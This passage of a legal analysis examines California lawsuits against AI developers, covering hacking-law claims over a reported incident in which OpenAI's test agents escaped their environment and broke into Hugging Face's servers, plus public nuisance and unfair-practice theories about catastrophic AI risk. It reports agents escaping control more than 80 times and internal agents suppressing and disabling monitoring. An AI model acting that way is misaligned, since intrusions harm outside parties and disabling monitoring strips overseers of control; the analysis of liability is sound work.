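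The most relevant recent decision came from the Ninth Circuit on August 4, 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website at customers' request. In March, a district judge barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts, finding that Amazon would probably win under both the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's hacking law (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit vacated the order because, in its view, "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" was responsible for the access, not Perplexity (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). No other federal appeals court had yet ruled on AI agents and the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

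This may well protect AI developers when a customer sends an agent somewhere it shouldn't go. But in the July incident, OpenAI both built the agents and gave them their task, so it was in the user's position. The comparison is imperfect, because Perplexity's customers had asked its agent to shop for them, whereas OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack Hugging Face.

The San Francisco judge doesn't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on the meaning of a California statute. Also, as Cooley and Wilson Sonsini describe it, the Ninth Circuit's ruling is about who "accesses" a computer, while section 502 also covers a person who "causes" the access. OpenAI's test almost certainly caused the access to Hugging Face, in the ordinary sense of the word. The remaining question is whether the company did so knowingly.

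### What the companies knew

California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI treats AI autonomy differently from the nonprofits' case. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in a flawed environment that they could exploit. He also alleges that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. This is a better theory for a lawsuit because it blames decisions that people made. But a company that should have foreseen an intrusion may not have known it would happen, and may only have been careless.

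Congress has also shown some reluctance to treat carelessness as hacking. The CFAA's provision for private suits excludes claims over the negligent design of software. That exclusion applies to suits brought under the act, so after *Rose* it probably doesn't bar a UCL claim, but the defendants can cite it to oppose a loose reading of "intentionally."

Willful blindness falls between carelessness and intent. The U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of escape before the attack. Only ignoring them could be willful blindness, because it would mean that engineers saw the signs and chose not to look further.

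Events after July strengthen the plaintiffs' position. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone reports that the company also disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. That history would make it hard for OpenAI to claim that another escape surprised it. OpenAI answers that it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports, and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If the new safeguards work, they weaken the argument that OpenAI knows further intrusions will follow.

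The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer runs a million tests a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending in an intrusion. The developer should expect about ten intrusions and can be practically certain of at least one, but it has no reason to expect one from any particular test. A court would have to decide whether the developer "knowingly" caused the ten. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, but they aren't charged with knowing homicide for selling them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, suggests limiting this sort of statistical knowledge to cases with a particular victim or a small group of likely victims. Here the potential victims include anyone with an internet connection, which is too large a group to fit that limit. A judge might be more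 receptive to a claim that the developer acted knowingly if it repeated the same test with the same known hole in its defenses, because the chance of an intrusion would then be high each time.

### What AB 316 changes

California passed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Civil Code section 1714.46. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI system harmed them, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

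So OpenAI probably couldn't argue that the agents' own choices broke the causal chain between its test and the damage at Hugging Face. This helps plaintiffs, especially in ordinary negligence cases, where the defendant's intent doesn't matter.

AB 316 helps the nonprofits less with claims under hacking laws. An OpenAI engineer could testify that nobody at the company knew the agents would leave the test environment. The nonprofits would object that this is just the autonomy defense reworded, but the company would have the better argument. A claim under section 502 requires knowledge, and denying knowledge is different from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. AB 316 doesn't remove the knowledge requirement or make a developer automatically liable for whatever its system does.

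The statute's wording creates a second problem for these plaintiffs because it covers harm "to the plaintiff." Hugging Face could easily invoke it. The nonprofits' own harm is the staff time they spent responding to AI dangers, and the companies may argue that an AI agent didn't cause that. A court might still accept the diverted time as harm from AI.

### From intrusions to training

In a letter to Sam Altman about the July attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law," citing consumer protection and data privacy statutes in particular (City & State Pennsylvania). Their caution is justified, given the difficulty over knowledge. Even so, a judge could find an intrusion unlawful without making new law, because breaking into someone else's computer was illegal long before AI agents existed.

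The plaintiffs can also fairly argue that intrusions are part of AI development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that were being tested, including one that OpenAI hadn't released, and Anthropic's three incidents also happened during evaluations. If OpenAI kept running such tests knowing that agents would break into other people's computers, the testing itself could be an unlawful business practice.

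But it would be unlawful because of how the company ran the tests. Another developer could train an equally capable model and break neither hacking law by testing it on a network with no outside connection, while a developer whose weaker model broke into a bank could violate both. Liability under section 502 or the CFAA doesn't depend on the two things the requested orders would restrict, which are how capable a system is and whether an AI system did the research behind it.

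The unlawful prong therefore depends almost entirely on public nuisance when applied to recursive self-improvement and the pursuit of AGI. So does nearly all of the claim against Google, Meta and SpaceX, because none of the incidents at the start of the complaint involved their systems.

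## Can building frontier AI be a public nuisance before a catastrophe happens?

Building frontier AI may be a public nuisance before a catastrophe happens, but only if the danger is specific enough for a judge to examine. California courts have treated fire hazards as public nuisances before any fire broke out, so the nonprofits don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But a judge can assess a hotel's fire code violations much more easily than the danger of an AI model that nobody has built yet, for which the nonprofits have mostly forecasts.

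### What counts as a public nuisance

Public nuisance began in England as a crime against the Crown. The first known statute on it, from the reign of Richard II, punished people who polluted waters and ditches near settlements. California wrote the old categories into its codes in 1872. Section 3479 of the Civil Code defines a nuisance as anything "injurious to health", anything indecent or offensive to the senses, or anything that obstructs "the free use of property" and so interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Blocking a river or a street also counts. Section 3480 makes a nuisance public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time, even if some suffer more than others.

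Section 370 of the California Penal Code repeats these definitions almost word for word, and section 372 makes it a misdemeanor to maintain a public nuisance. The nonprofits' reported allegations about public health and the use of property follow this wording closely.

The leading modern decision is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). The city attorney of San Jose sued 38 alleged gang members who had taken over Rocksprings, a four-block neighborhood where residents stayed indoors and kept their children from playing outside. The trial judge's preliminary injunction barred the defendants from even standing or sitting together in public there. The California Supreme Court upheld the ban, rejecting an appeals court's view that a judge could enjoin only acts that were themselves crimes. This helps the AI plaintiffs, because training a model isn't itself a crime.

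The justices also explained that a plaintiff must prove the interference is both substantial and unreasonable, because nearly everything people do annoys or endangers somebody. An interference is substantial if it causes significant harm that would seriously bother a normal person. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a judge weighs the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the activity, as an impartial observer would. The defendant must also have caused the interference and, under later cases, done so knowingly.

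The weighing is awkward for AI. Human extinction would outweigh any benefit, but a judge has to discount it somehow for being uncertain, while the benefits to people who already use AI are not uncertain at all. (In *Diamond v. General Motors*, a 1971 smog case that the lawyers Faulk and Gray discuss, a California appeals court left a problem of this kind to the legislature.)

*Acuna* could also hurt the nonprofits' case, because under it only the legislature can define public nuisance, and judges may not stretch the definition to reach conduct they dislike. The justices gave the example of a moneylender twice convicted of usury. In 1930 an appeals court called his business despicable but refused to enjoin it as a nuisance because it didn't fit section 3479.

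The companies can't easily defend themselves by arguing that California permits AI development, though. Section 3482 of the Civil Code protects acts done under the express authority of a statute, but the California Supreme Court has limited that protection to cases where the legislature contemplated the very act that causes the injury. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires safety frameworks and incident reports but doesn't authorize anyone to build a particular model.

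### The special-injury rule

Private citizens can't normally sue over a public nuisance, because section 3493 of the California Civil Code lets a private person sue only if the nuisance is "specially injurious to himself, but not otherwise." Section 731 of the California Code of Civil Procedure lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue in the name of the people without showing a special injury.

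The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2020. Public Nuisance* (2025), the standard jury instruction, requires a private plaintiff to have suffered a different type of harm from the general public. The cases behind it are not fully consistent. In *Venuto v. Owens Corning Fiberglas* (1971), an appeals court required an injury different in kind, so a heavier dose of the same pollution was not enough. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), a case about a young girl with asthma and secondhand smoke at an apartment complex, another appeals court said *Venuto* was wrong if it prevented people from suing over their own personal injuries. A plaintiff can also avoid the rule by proving a private nuisance, an interference with the plaintiff's own land.

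Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into, could easily show a special injury. The nonprofits would have a weaker argument, that they had to reassign staff and the general public didn't. Section 3493 is about harm from the nuisance itself, and the nonprofits' staff spent that time opposing it. If reassigning staff were enough, any group could create a special injury by campaigning.

So it matters a great deal whether the nonprofits can avoid section 3493's special-injury rule by suing under the UCL. They have a good argument that they can if they base their claim on the Penal Code's crime of public nuisance, which has no such rule. A prosecutor can charge somebody with maintaining a public nuisance without finding a specially injured victim, so the rule in section 3493 limits who may sue and isn't part of what makes a nuisance unlawful.

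The defendants will point to the words "but not otherwise" in section 3493. The criminal statute in the cigarette case that established the borrowing rule didn't mention private suits, whereas section 3493 expressly forbids most of them. The companies can argue that the UCL doesn't override this kind of bar, and that without it anyone who diverted a few hours of staff time could bring suits that the legislature left to public lawyers. The nonprofits can reply that section 3493 restricts "an action for a public nuisance" and theirs is an action for unfair competition, which has narrower remedies and a standing test that voters set in 2004. The nonprofits' reading seems to fit the wording slightly better. The famous nuisance cases don't settle the question, because cities, counties or the state brought most of them.

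### Paint, guns and opioids

Those cases do show how far back along a chain of events a court will go to find somebody responsible.

The best precedent for the nonprofits is a lead paint case, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). According to Justia's summary, ten California cities and counties had won an order for three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard from people's homes. The companies objected that no statute or regulation had declared lead paint inside homes unlawful. The appeals court held that this didn't prevent a judge from calling it a public nuisance. Neltner (2017) explains in *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* that the companies were liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while actually knowing of the hazard. The California Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal.

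The AI plaintiffs can use both points. No statute forbids training a more capable model, and the executives' warnings are good evidence of knowledge. The causation standard in *ConAgra* also favors plaintiffs. A defendant's conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, but even a very minor contribution qualifies if it is real and not just theoretical. That would help the plaintiffs here because each of the five developers will blame the other four.

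But the appeals court also took away part of the award, because the evidence didn't show that the companies' promotion had caused the lead paint in homes built after 1950. Even under a generous standard, plaintiffs need evidence for each part of the harm. The paint was also already on the walls, and the judges didn't have to predict whether lead would turn out to be poisonous.

The gun case, *In re Firearm Cases* (2005), is much worse for the nonprofits. According to a statement by the gun maker Ruger (2005), the plaintiffs included San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and several other cities and counties. They sued gun makers, distributors and retailers for public nuisance and under the UCL, as the nonprofits do now. They claimed that the defendants distributed guns in a way that let criminals get them. The defendants argued that nobody had connected their business practices to the guns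 criminals acquired, and that expert opinion couldn't fill the gap. The California Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for the defendants on both claims. It thought the plaintiffs had reached "too far back in the chain of distribution" by suing makers of a lawful, non-defective product who sold only to federally licensed buyers.

The cities had tried to avoid the causation problem by citing *Claibourne*, an old case about a dealer whose stamps other people might later have used to cheat collectors. They argued from it that creating a risk of harm was enough. The California Court of Appeal held that *Claibourne* had not removed the need for a causal link. The nonprofits' case against Google, Meta and SpaceX is almost entirely about creating a risk, so the three companies will surely quote that passage. The nonprofits can answer that the court left room for similar theories "under different evidence."

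How closely an AI developer resembles a gun maker depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a terrorist uses a model to make a bioweapon, the developer is roughly in the position of a gun maker, because a criminal stands between its product and the victims. Its position is somewhat worse if it runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and shut the model off, as a gun maker can't do with a gun it has sold. If AI agents escape and do the damage themselves, no other person stands between the product and the victims, and under AB 316 the developer can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. So the nonprofits' loss-of-control theory is stronger on causation than their bioweapons theory.

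A product's usefulness can help defeat a public nuisance claim, as it did in a California opioid case. Three counties and the city of Oakland sued four groups of drug makers under nuisance law, the UCL and the false advertising law, saying misleading marketing had fed the opioid epidemic. In 2021, after a trial, Judge Peter Wilson of Orange County Superior Court ruled against them. He found that they had not separated medically appropriate prescriptions from inappropriate ones or shown that marketing had caused the inappropriate ones. He held that harm from appropriate prescriptions couldn't be a public nuisance, given the drugs' medical value. The decision doesn't bind the judge in San Francisco, but AI companies could similarly argue that the nonprofits must separate the dangerous part of AI development from the part that produces better medicine and software.

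That is sometimes possible. In 2022 a federal judge found Walgreens liable for contributing to a public nuisance in San Francisco because its pharmacies had filled opioid prescriptions for years without properly checking suspicious ones. The evidence was about Walgreens's own failures.

### The plastics suit against ExxonMobil

The AI case most closely resembles a suit by environmental nonprofits that accuse ExxonMobil of creating a plastic pollution crisis. Like the AI plaintiffs, they filed in state court, cited resources they had diverted from other work, and sought injunctions. ExxonMobil moved the case to federal court. In *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the nuisance claim proceed and dismissed the UCL claim, but gave the nonprofits 30 days to amend it.

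ExxonMobil argued that nuisance law doesn't cover the makers of ordinary products unless they promote them for a hazardous use. Judge Richard Seeborg thought this too narrow. The complaint alleged that ExxonMobil made and distributed single-use plastics it knew would inevitably pollute, and suggested that recycling would take care of them. He ruled that this, if true, was enough active conduct for a nuisance claim. He said the gun decision had turned on a lack of evidence, and evidence wasn't yet relevant here because he was ruling only on whether the complaint stated a claim.

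An AI company that trains and releases models while knowing they are dangerous is at least comparable to a plastics maker. But the word "inevitably" is important in the plastics case. Plastic that never breaks down safely is certain to end up somewhere, whereas even the most worried executives only assign a probability to an AI catastrophe.

The environmental groups' UCL claim failed for a reason that should worry the AI plaintiffs. The groups based their claim under the unlawful prong on wildlife statutes that forbid anyone to "permit" pollution to pass into state waters. Seeborg ruled that a company can't permit something it no longer controls, and ExxonMobil had no control over a bottle after selling the plastic. The groups asked him to use nuisance law to read "permit" more broadly. He refused, writing that nuisance concepts "support the nuisance law claim, not the UCL claim deriving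 from it."

The defendants will rely heavily on that sentence, but Seeborg was interpreting a wildlife statute and did not decide whether public nuisance can itself be the predicate law for a UCL claim. His point about control may even help the nonprofits' argument about the July attack, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.

The AI nonprofits are also more exposed than the environmental groups were, because they have only a UCL claim. If a judge dismisses it, as Seeborg dismissed the environmental groups' UCL claim, the AI nonprofits will have no nuisance claim left. The environmental groups had pleaded nuisance separately and satisfied section 3493 by also alleging a private nuisance, which ExxonMobil didn't challenge.

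### Are the intrusions already a public nuisance?

The attacks that have already happened don't require anyone to predict harm. Hetzscholdt notes that OpenAI acknowledged the July intrusion, that Hugging Face published its own findings, and that outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated parts of it. The break-in is easy to describe as interference with the free use of Hugging Face's property.

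The harm is harder to describe as public. In *Acuna* the justices relied on the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older edition of the summary of American injury law, which distinguishes a right common to everybody from each person's right not to be assaulted, defrauded or carelessly injured. A burglary violates the second kind of right, and burglaries of a hundred houses may still be a hundred private wrongs. The companies will say the same of hacked servers.

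In Rocksprings, a four-block neighborhood in San Jose, separate assaults, thefts and acts of vandalism together made residents afraid to go outside. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofit plaintiffs could try to show similar harm online. A single attack might affect a considerable number of people at once, for instance by taking a widely used platform offline. Thousands of intrusions in a few months might also force every hospital and local government to spend money defending itself from AI agents. But the thousands of events the plaintiffs cite don't show how many people lost the use of anything, whereas San Jose submitted 48 sworn declarations about life in Rocksprings.

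Even if the nonprofits can prove all this, past intrusions can establish a nuisance only against the companies whose systems carried them out. That nuisance would consist of the intrusions themselves, so the nonprofits would need another argument to show that the risk of a world-ending catastrophe is also a nuisance.

### When a court will stop a threatened nuisance

In September 2026, two months before the nonprofits sued, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone could sue over AI risk before a disaster happens, and the lawyers were doubtful.

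California law can treat a dangerous condition as a nuisance before it causes an accident. In *McIvor v. Mercer-Fraser Co.* (1946), an appeals court said that "mere apprehension of injury from a dangerous condition" may be a nuisance if it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of property. Two years later, in *People v. Oliver*, another court held that a fire hazard, at least together with other bad conditions, can be a public nuisance. In *City of Bakersfield v. Miller* (1966), the California Supreme Court reviewed a ruling that a hotel was a public nuisance because it was a fire hazard under the city's building code. The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction on nuisance also includes a fire hazard or other "potentially dangerous condition", but it refers to a danger to the plaintiff's own property.

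In these cases the dangerous thing already existed. Officials could check the hotel against a written code, and they knew from long experience how buildings like it burn. California has no such code for AI models, and nobody has experience of a superintelligence. The plaintiffs' best comparison is probably with models the companies already have, because experts can test them.

*Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994) illustrates the other side. The owners of a business center next to jet fuel tanks at John Wayne Airport feared a fire or an explosion. An appeals court rejected their private nuisance claim because fear of a future injury, on its own, doesn't interfere with anyone's use of land. It rejected their public nuisance claim because everyone nearby faced the same danger, so the owners had no special injury. That second ruling closely fits the AI case,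 since extinction would harm everyone. But it concerned who could sue. If the UCL frees the nonprofits from section 3493, they could argue that *Koll-Irvine* leaves open whether a danger to everybody is a public nuisance.

None of these decisions sets a minimum probability. The clearest discussion is in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), an Illinois case that doesn't bind California courts. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine and remove the waste, because substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the test was too strict. He thought a court should require a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe.

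The AI case depends more on this disagreement than on anything in the California Codes. If a judge requires that harm be highly probable, the claim about catastrophe fails on the plaintiffs' own evidence. Under Ryan's approach it might succeed, because no harm could be more severe. But his approach has no obvious limit. Even a one in a million chance of everyone dying amounts to thousands of deaths on average, so a judge could ban almost any new technology that somebody could connect to extinction by a plausible story. A sensible judge who followed Ryan would probably still want evidence to support the estimated probability.

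### What a judge could do with 25 percent

The best-known number in the case is the 25 percent chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave of AI's future going very badly.

A 25 percent chance of disaster doesn't automatically defeat the nonprofits' claim, even though a civil plaintiff has to prove things to be more likely than not. That standard applies to whether the danger exists. The judge in the hotel case didn't have to find that the hotel would probably burn down, because it was enough that it was probably a fire hazard. A hotel with a 25 percent chance of burning down with its guests inside would be considered unsafe. The nonprofits could similarly try to prove that AI development more likely than not carries a 25 percent risk of disaster.

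The 25 percent figure also isn't a yearly rate, and Amodei's statement, as the plaintiffs quote it, has no end date. If the risk is the same every year and the 25 percent covers the next N years, then the yearly risk p satisfies 1 − (1 − p)^N = 0.25, so p depends heavily on N.

| Period that the 25 percent covers | Risk in one year | Risk during a three-year lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.8% | 8.3% |
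| 25 years | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 100 years | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The risk almost certainly isn't constant, and the plaintiffs say it grows as the systems become more capable. But a court deciding whether harm is close enough to prevent needs some idea of when it might happen, and the estimate doesn't provide one.

Amodei's 25 percent figure also covers developers in China and companies that don't exist yet, so it doesn't measure the risk from any one company. Suppose, for illustration, that if all five defendants stopped, the risk would fall only to 15 percent because others would carry on. The defendants would then be responsible for ten percentage points between them. If Anthropic alone stopped, the risk might fall to 24 percent, or it might rise if Anthropic's safety work does more good than its models do harm, as the company would presumably argue. One percentage point of risk of a global catastrophe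 is hardly negligible, so it could satisfy the generous test from *ConAgra* if somebody proved it. Amodei's remark can't prove it because it doesn't compare the risk with and without Anthropic.

A judge could fairly infer from Amodei's remark that Anthropic's leadership takes the danger seriously and knew about it while building new models, which would help meet the knowledge requirement. The remark is much better evidence against Anthropic than against Google or Meta, since a company must answer for what its own chief executive says but not for a competitor's opinions. It is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because Amodei didn't get the 25 percent from a record of past disasters, and another well-informed person could say 2 percent or 60.

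The nonprofits would do better to rely on counts of actual events. The most promising is OpenAI's reported count of more than 80 losses of control, if the nonprofits can also find out how many tests it ran. That could support a finding that further intrusions are likely, which is the kind of threatened harm courts are used to assessing. To show a threatened catastrophe, the nonprofits would also need an expert to explain how an escape like the one in July could become unstoppable, and how likely that is for the models each company is about to build.

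## Is frontier AI development "unfair" or "fraudulent" under the statute?

A court could find frontier AI development unfair, depending on which of three competing tests the judge applies. Fraud is a much poorer fit, and the nonprofits apparently don't allege it. The unfair prong is their fallback if the judge decides that building frontier AI isn't a public nuisance, because a plaintiff can win under that prong without showing that the defendant broke another law.

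### A word without a settled meaning

The statute doesn't define "unfair". The best-known attempt to define it is the California Supreme Court's 1999 decision in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* Los Angeles Cellular was one of two companies licensed to run a mobile phone network in its area. It sold phones below cost and made up the loss with profits from phone service, which the law barred competing phone sellers from earning. The sellers failed to prove that the company had meant to destroy them, so it hadn't violated the state's ban on predatory pricing. The justices held that its prices might still be unfair and ordered a new trial on that question.

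Until then, appeals courts had defined "unfair" loosely. Some condemned any practice that was immoral, oppressive or against public policy, and others weighed a practice's usefulness against its harm. The justices called these definitions "too amorphous" to give guidance. For suits between direct competitors, they adopted a narrower test, under which conduct is unfair if it threatens an early-stage violation of antitrust law, violates the policy or spirit of an antitrust law, or otherwise significantly threatens or harms competition. Justice Kennard dissented from this part because she thought "unfair" had always meant deceptive and that the new test would leave businesses even less certain about what the law allowed.

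The majority said in a footnote that its reasoning did not apply to suits by consumers. The four nonprofits don't compete with the AI companies, and the competitor test would fit their case poorly anyway, because they object to too much competition rather than too little.

The California Supreme Court has never said which test of unfairness applies when the plaintiff is not the defendant's competitor. *"Unfairness" in consumer protection cases* (Axelrad, 2025) sorts the appeals courts' answers into three groups, and *Three-way split on "unfair" conduct* (UCL Practitioner, 2020) reports that an appeals court described the same split in a mortgage case.

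| Test | A practice is unfair if... | Leading cases |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | it is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers, and the harm outweighs the usefulness | *Smith v. State Farm* (2001), *Drum v. San Fernando Valley Bar Association* (2010) |
| Tethering | it violates a public policy that the plaintiff can find in a specific statute, regulation or constitutional provision | *Gregory v. Albertson's* (2002), *Durell v. Sharp Healthcare* (2010) |
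| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | it causes consumers a substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably have avoided and that benefits don't outweigh | *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), *Davis v. Ford Motor Credit* (2009) |

The justices could have chosen among them in 2024, in *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System*. An emergency room patient argued that a hospital should have warned her about a fee before treating her, although the detailed rules on hospital prices didn't require it to. The justices called the standard "currently unsettled" and didn't settle it. They ruled for the hospital because another duty to disclose would have upset the balance lawmakers had struck between clear prices and prompt emergency care. Axelrad reads this as a step toward limiting the unfair prong, since the existing rules mattered even though the court hadn't picked a test. The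 AI companies will surely compare the hospital pricing rules to SB 53.

When published appeals court decisions conflict, a California trial judge may follow whichever seems best reasoned. The San Francisco judge could therefore use any of the three tests, and that choice may affect the outcome as much as the evidence does.

### Weighing harm against usefulness

If one of the defendants trained and released a model more capable than the best one it had on November 12, the judge would apply the balancing test by weighing the model's benefits against the harm it causes or risks causing.

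The companies could cite many benefits, in fields from software and scientific research to medicine. They could also argue that a strong American industry keeps the country ahead of China, which is President Trump's reason for favoring rapid development, according to the Associated Press. The nonprofits would point to the intrusions of 2026, the danger that someone uses a model to make a bioweapon, and the possibility that people permanently lose control of the technology.

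The judge should count only the benefits and harms that a new model would add. The nonprofits aren't asking anyone to switch off existing models, so the companies can't count those models' benefits. Likewise, the July attack on Hugging Face doesn't count as a harm of a new model, though it is evidence of what one might do. This comparison helps the nonprofits if a freeze means waiting a couple of years for a better model, because people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. It helps them much less if the freeze is permanent, because that would also give up every later improvement. Press accounts of the order they want mention no end date.

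Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs treat not fully understanding a system as the same as being unable to control it. He argues that nobody can predict an aircraft or a drug with complete certainty, yet society allows both because people can assess and monitor the risks. He is right that the two differ. But his comparison partly favors the plaintiffs, because an aircraft maker or drug company has to satisfy a federal regulator before selling its product, while California doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model.

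The executives' warnings are also more useful here than in a nuisance claim, where they mainly prove knowledge. It is at least arguably unethical, in the ordinary sense, to take a risk with other people's lives that you consider large without asking them. That argument doesn't apply to a company that wrongly believes its product is safe. Anthropic would presumably answer that its presence at the frontier makes the outcome better, because less careful companies would otherwise lead. If that is true, its conduct isn't unethical, but a judge can't tell from the complaint whether it is true.

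Because of that uncertainty, the balancing test is the nonprofits' best hope of surviving a demurrer. In *McKell v. Washington Mutual* (2006), borrowers accused a bank of overcharging for services connected with their home loans. The appeals court let their unfairness claim proceed because a judge usually needs evidence from both sides to decide such a question. But these claims can still fail without a trial, as one did in *Drum*, where a lawyer sued a local bar association for refusing to sell him its mailing list to advertise his mediation services. The AI plaintiffs allege a more serious harm than he did.

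A trial would be harder for the plaintiffs. The judge would have to decide how much weight to give a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure, a difficulty that also arises in nuisance law. The justices in *Cel-Tech* also warned judges not to impose "their own notions of the day as to what is fair or unfair." A ruling that the risk of superintelligence outweighs the hope of better medicine would closely resemble what they warned against.

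### Finding the policy in a statute

Under the tethering test, the judge doesn't make that judgment. In *Gregory v. Albertson's*, the plaintiff claimed that a supermarket chain violated the state's policy against urban blight by keeping a leased store empty. The appeals court required her to tie the policy to a specific legal provision. California had redevelopment laws aimed at blight, but the court found no policy in them against a private company leaving its store closed.

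UCL Practitioner's *New opinion addresses UCL "unlawful" and "unfair" prongs* (2018) covers *Candelore v. Tinder*, in which an appeals court held that the dating app would violate California's Unruh Act, a civil rights law, if it were proved to have charged older users more. The pricing would also be unfair because it would violate the policy behind that act. A specific statute can therefore support claims under both prongs.

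No statute does this for the training of more capable models. SB 53 shows that California's legislature worries about catastrophic AI risk, but the legislature responded by requiring disclosure. The *Gregory* court treated the redevelopment laws as proof that lawmakers saw a problem, not as a policy against the particular conduct, and a judge who follows *Gregory* would probably treat SB 53 the same way. The federal ban on biological weapons isn't a policy against general-purpose models either.

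The nonprofits could also rely on the nuisance statutes. But if the judge has already found that AI development isn't a nuisance, it is hard to see how it could violate the policy of nuisance law for the same reasons. The companies can cite a 2024 California Court of Appeal decision on consumers' claim that Apple's treatment of Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, was unfair. The trial judge had dismissed the claim by relying on *Chavez v. Whirlpool* (2001), in which an appeals court held that conduct antitrust law allows as reasonable can't be unfair for the same reason. The consumers argued that this contradicted *Cel-Tech*, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. The logic is similar for nuisance, though the argument may not carry over because antitrust law has its own detailed rules on what a company may do alone.

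Tethering works far better for the intrusions because it could get around the hacking claim's biggest weakness, that OpenAI may not have known its agents would break into Hugging Face. Section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's hacking law, opens with the legislature's policy of protecting people, businesses and government agencies from unauthorized access to their computers. A company that repeatedly lets its agents out of a poorly sealed test environment arguably violates that policy even if nobody knew what would happen.

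*Cel-Tech* is a good precedent for this step. Los Angeles Cellular lacked the purpose that the predatory pricing law required, but the justices still allowed the unfairness claim, because a law that punishes only deliberate conduct doesn't make the same conduct lawful when it's accidental. *Cel-Tech* was a dispute between competitors, so the judge doesn't have to extend its reasoning to this lawsuit. If the judge does, the nonprofits would have a real claim against OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic, though over careless testing rather than the pursuit of more capable AI.

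### People who never agreed to the risk

The third test comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices and which the FTC enforces. Axelrad notes that Congress didn't let private citizens sue under the act because it feared a flood of trivial claims under such a broad standard. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court quoted an older view that federal decisions about section 5 are "more than ordinarily persuasive" in UCL cases.

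California consumers have often lost under this test because they could have avoided the injury. In *Davis*, a man objected to late fees on his car loan that he could have avoided by paying on time. In *Camacho*, an uninsured driver objected to how an insurer tried to collect money from him after an accident, and the court pointed out that he could have bought insurance, as the law required.

The nonprofits are in a much better position on this point. Canceling a ChatGPT subscription won't protect people from an engineered disease or stop an AI agent from getting into their hospital's records, and patients can't inspect the security of either the hospital or OpenAI.

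The companies may reply that the test protects consumers, and that people who have never used their products aren't consumers. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), from the federal appeals court for California, is a good answer. Neovi ran a website that let people create and send checks without properly verifying that the account belonged to them. Fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. The court held Neovi responsible for an unfair practice, even though the victims had never dealt with it and other people had committed the fraud. Neovi's responsibility for other people's misuse matters for bioweapons, because a terrorist who misuses an AI model is in roughly the same position as those fraudsters.

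But Neovi's victims had already lost money. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a "significant risk of concrete harm" can be a substantial injury, but a merely speculative harm can't. The risk of another intrusion like the one in July probably counts as significant. The nonprofits couldn't use Amodei's 25 percent figure to settle whether the risk of extinction does too, and this test doesn't make that question easier to answer.

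The last step compares the injury with the benefits "to consumers or competition," so competition counts in the companies' favor. Competition among five developers gives customers better models and lower prices, and a freeze on capability would remove much of the reason to compete.

The FTC may eventually provide some guidance. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and in October it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. If the FTC concluded that their testing was unfair, a California judge using the federal test would have good reason to give that conclusion weight, but an investigation alone is very little evidence either way.

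A judge who applies the balancing test would probably let the claim about capability go to discovery, while one who requires tethering would probably dismiss it and keep the part about intrusions. The federal test falls somewhere between the two. It favors the nonprofits on whether people can avoid the danger, but they would still need evidence that the danger is more than speculative.

### The race as an unfair practice

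According to EconoTimes, the plaintiffs argue that competition pushes companies toward more capable AI. The Associated Press quotes their complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

They are describing a collective action problem. Suppose each of the five developers adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A developer that stops alone gives up its business and profits, but reduces the risk to everyone only from five points to four. Each may decide that this isn't worth it, so all five continue, even if they would all prefer that everybody stop.

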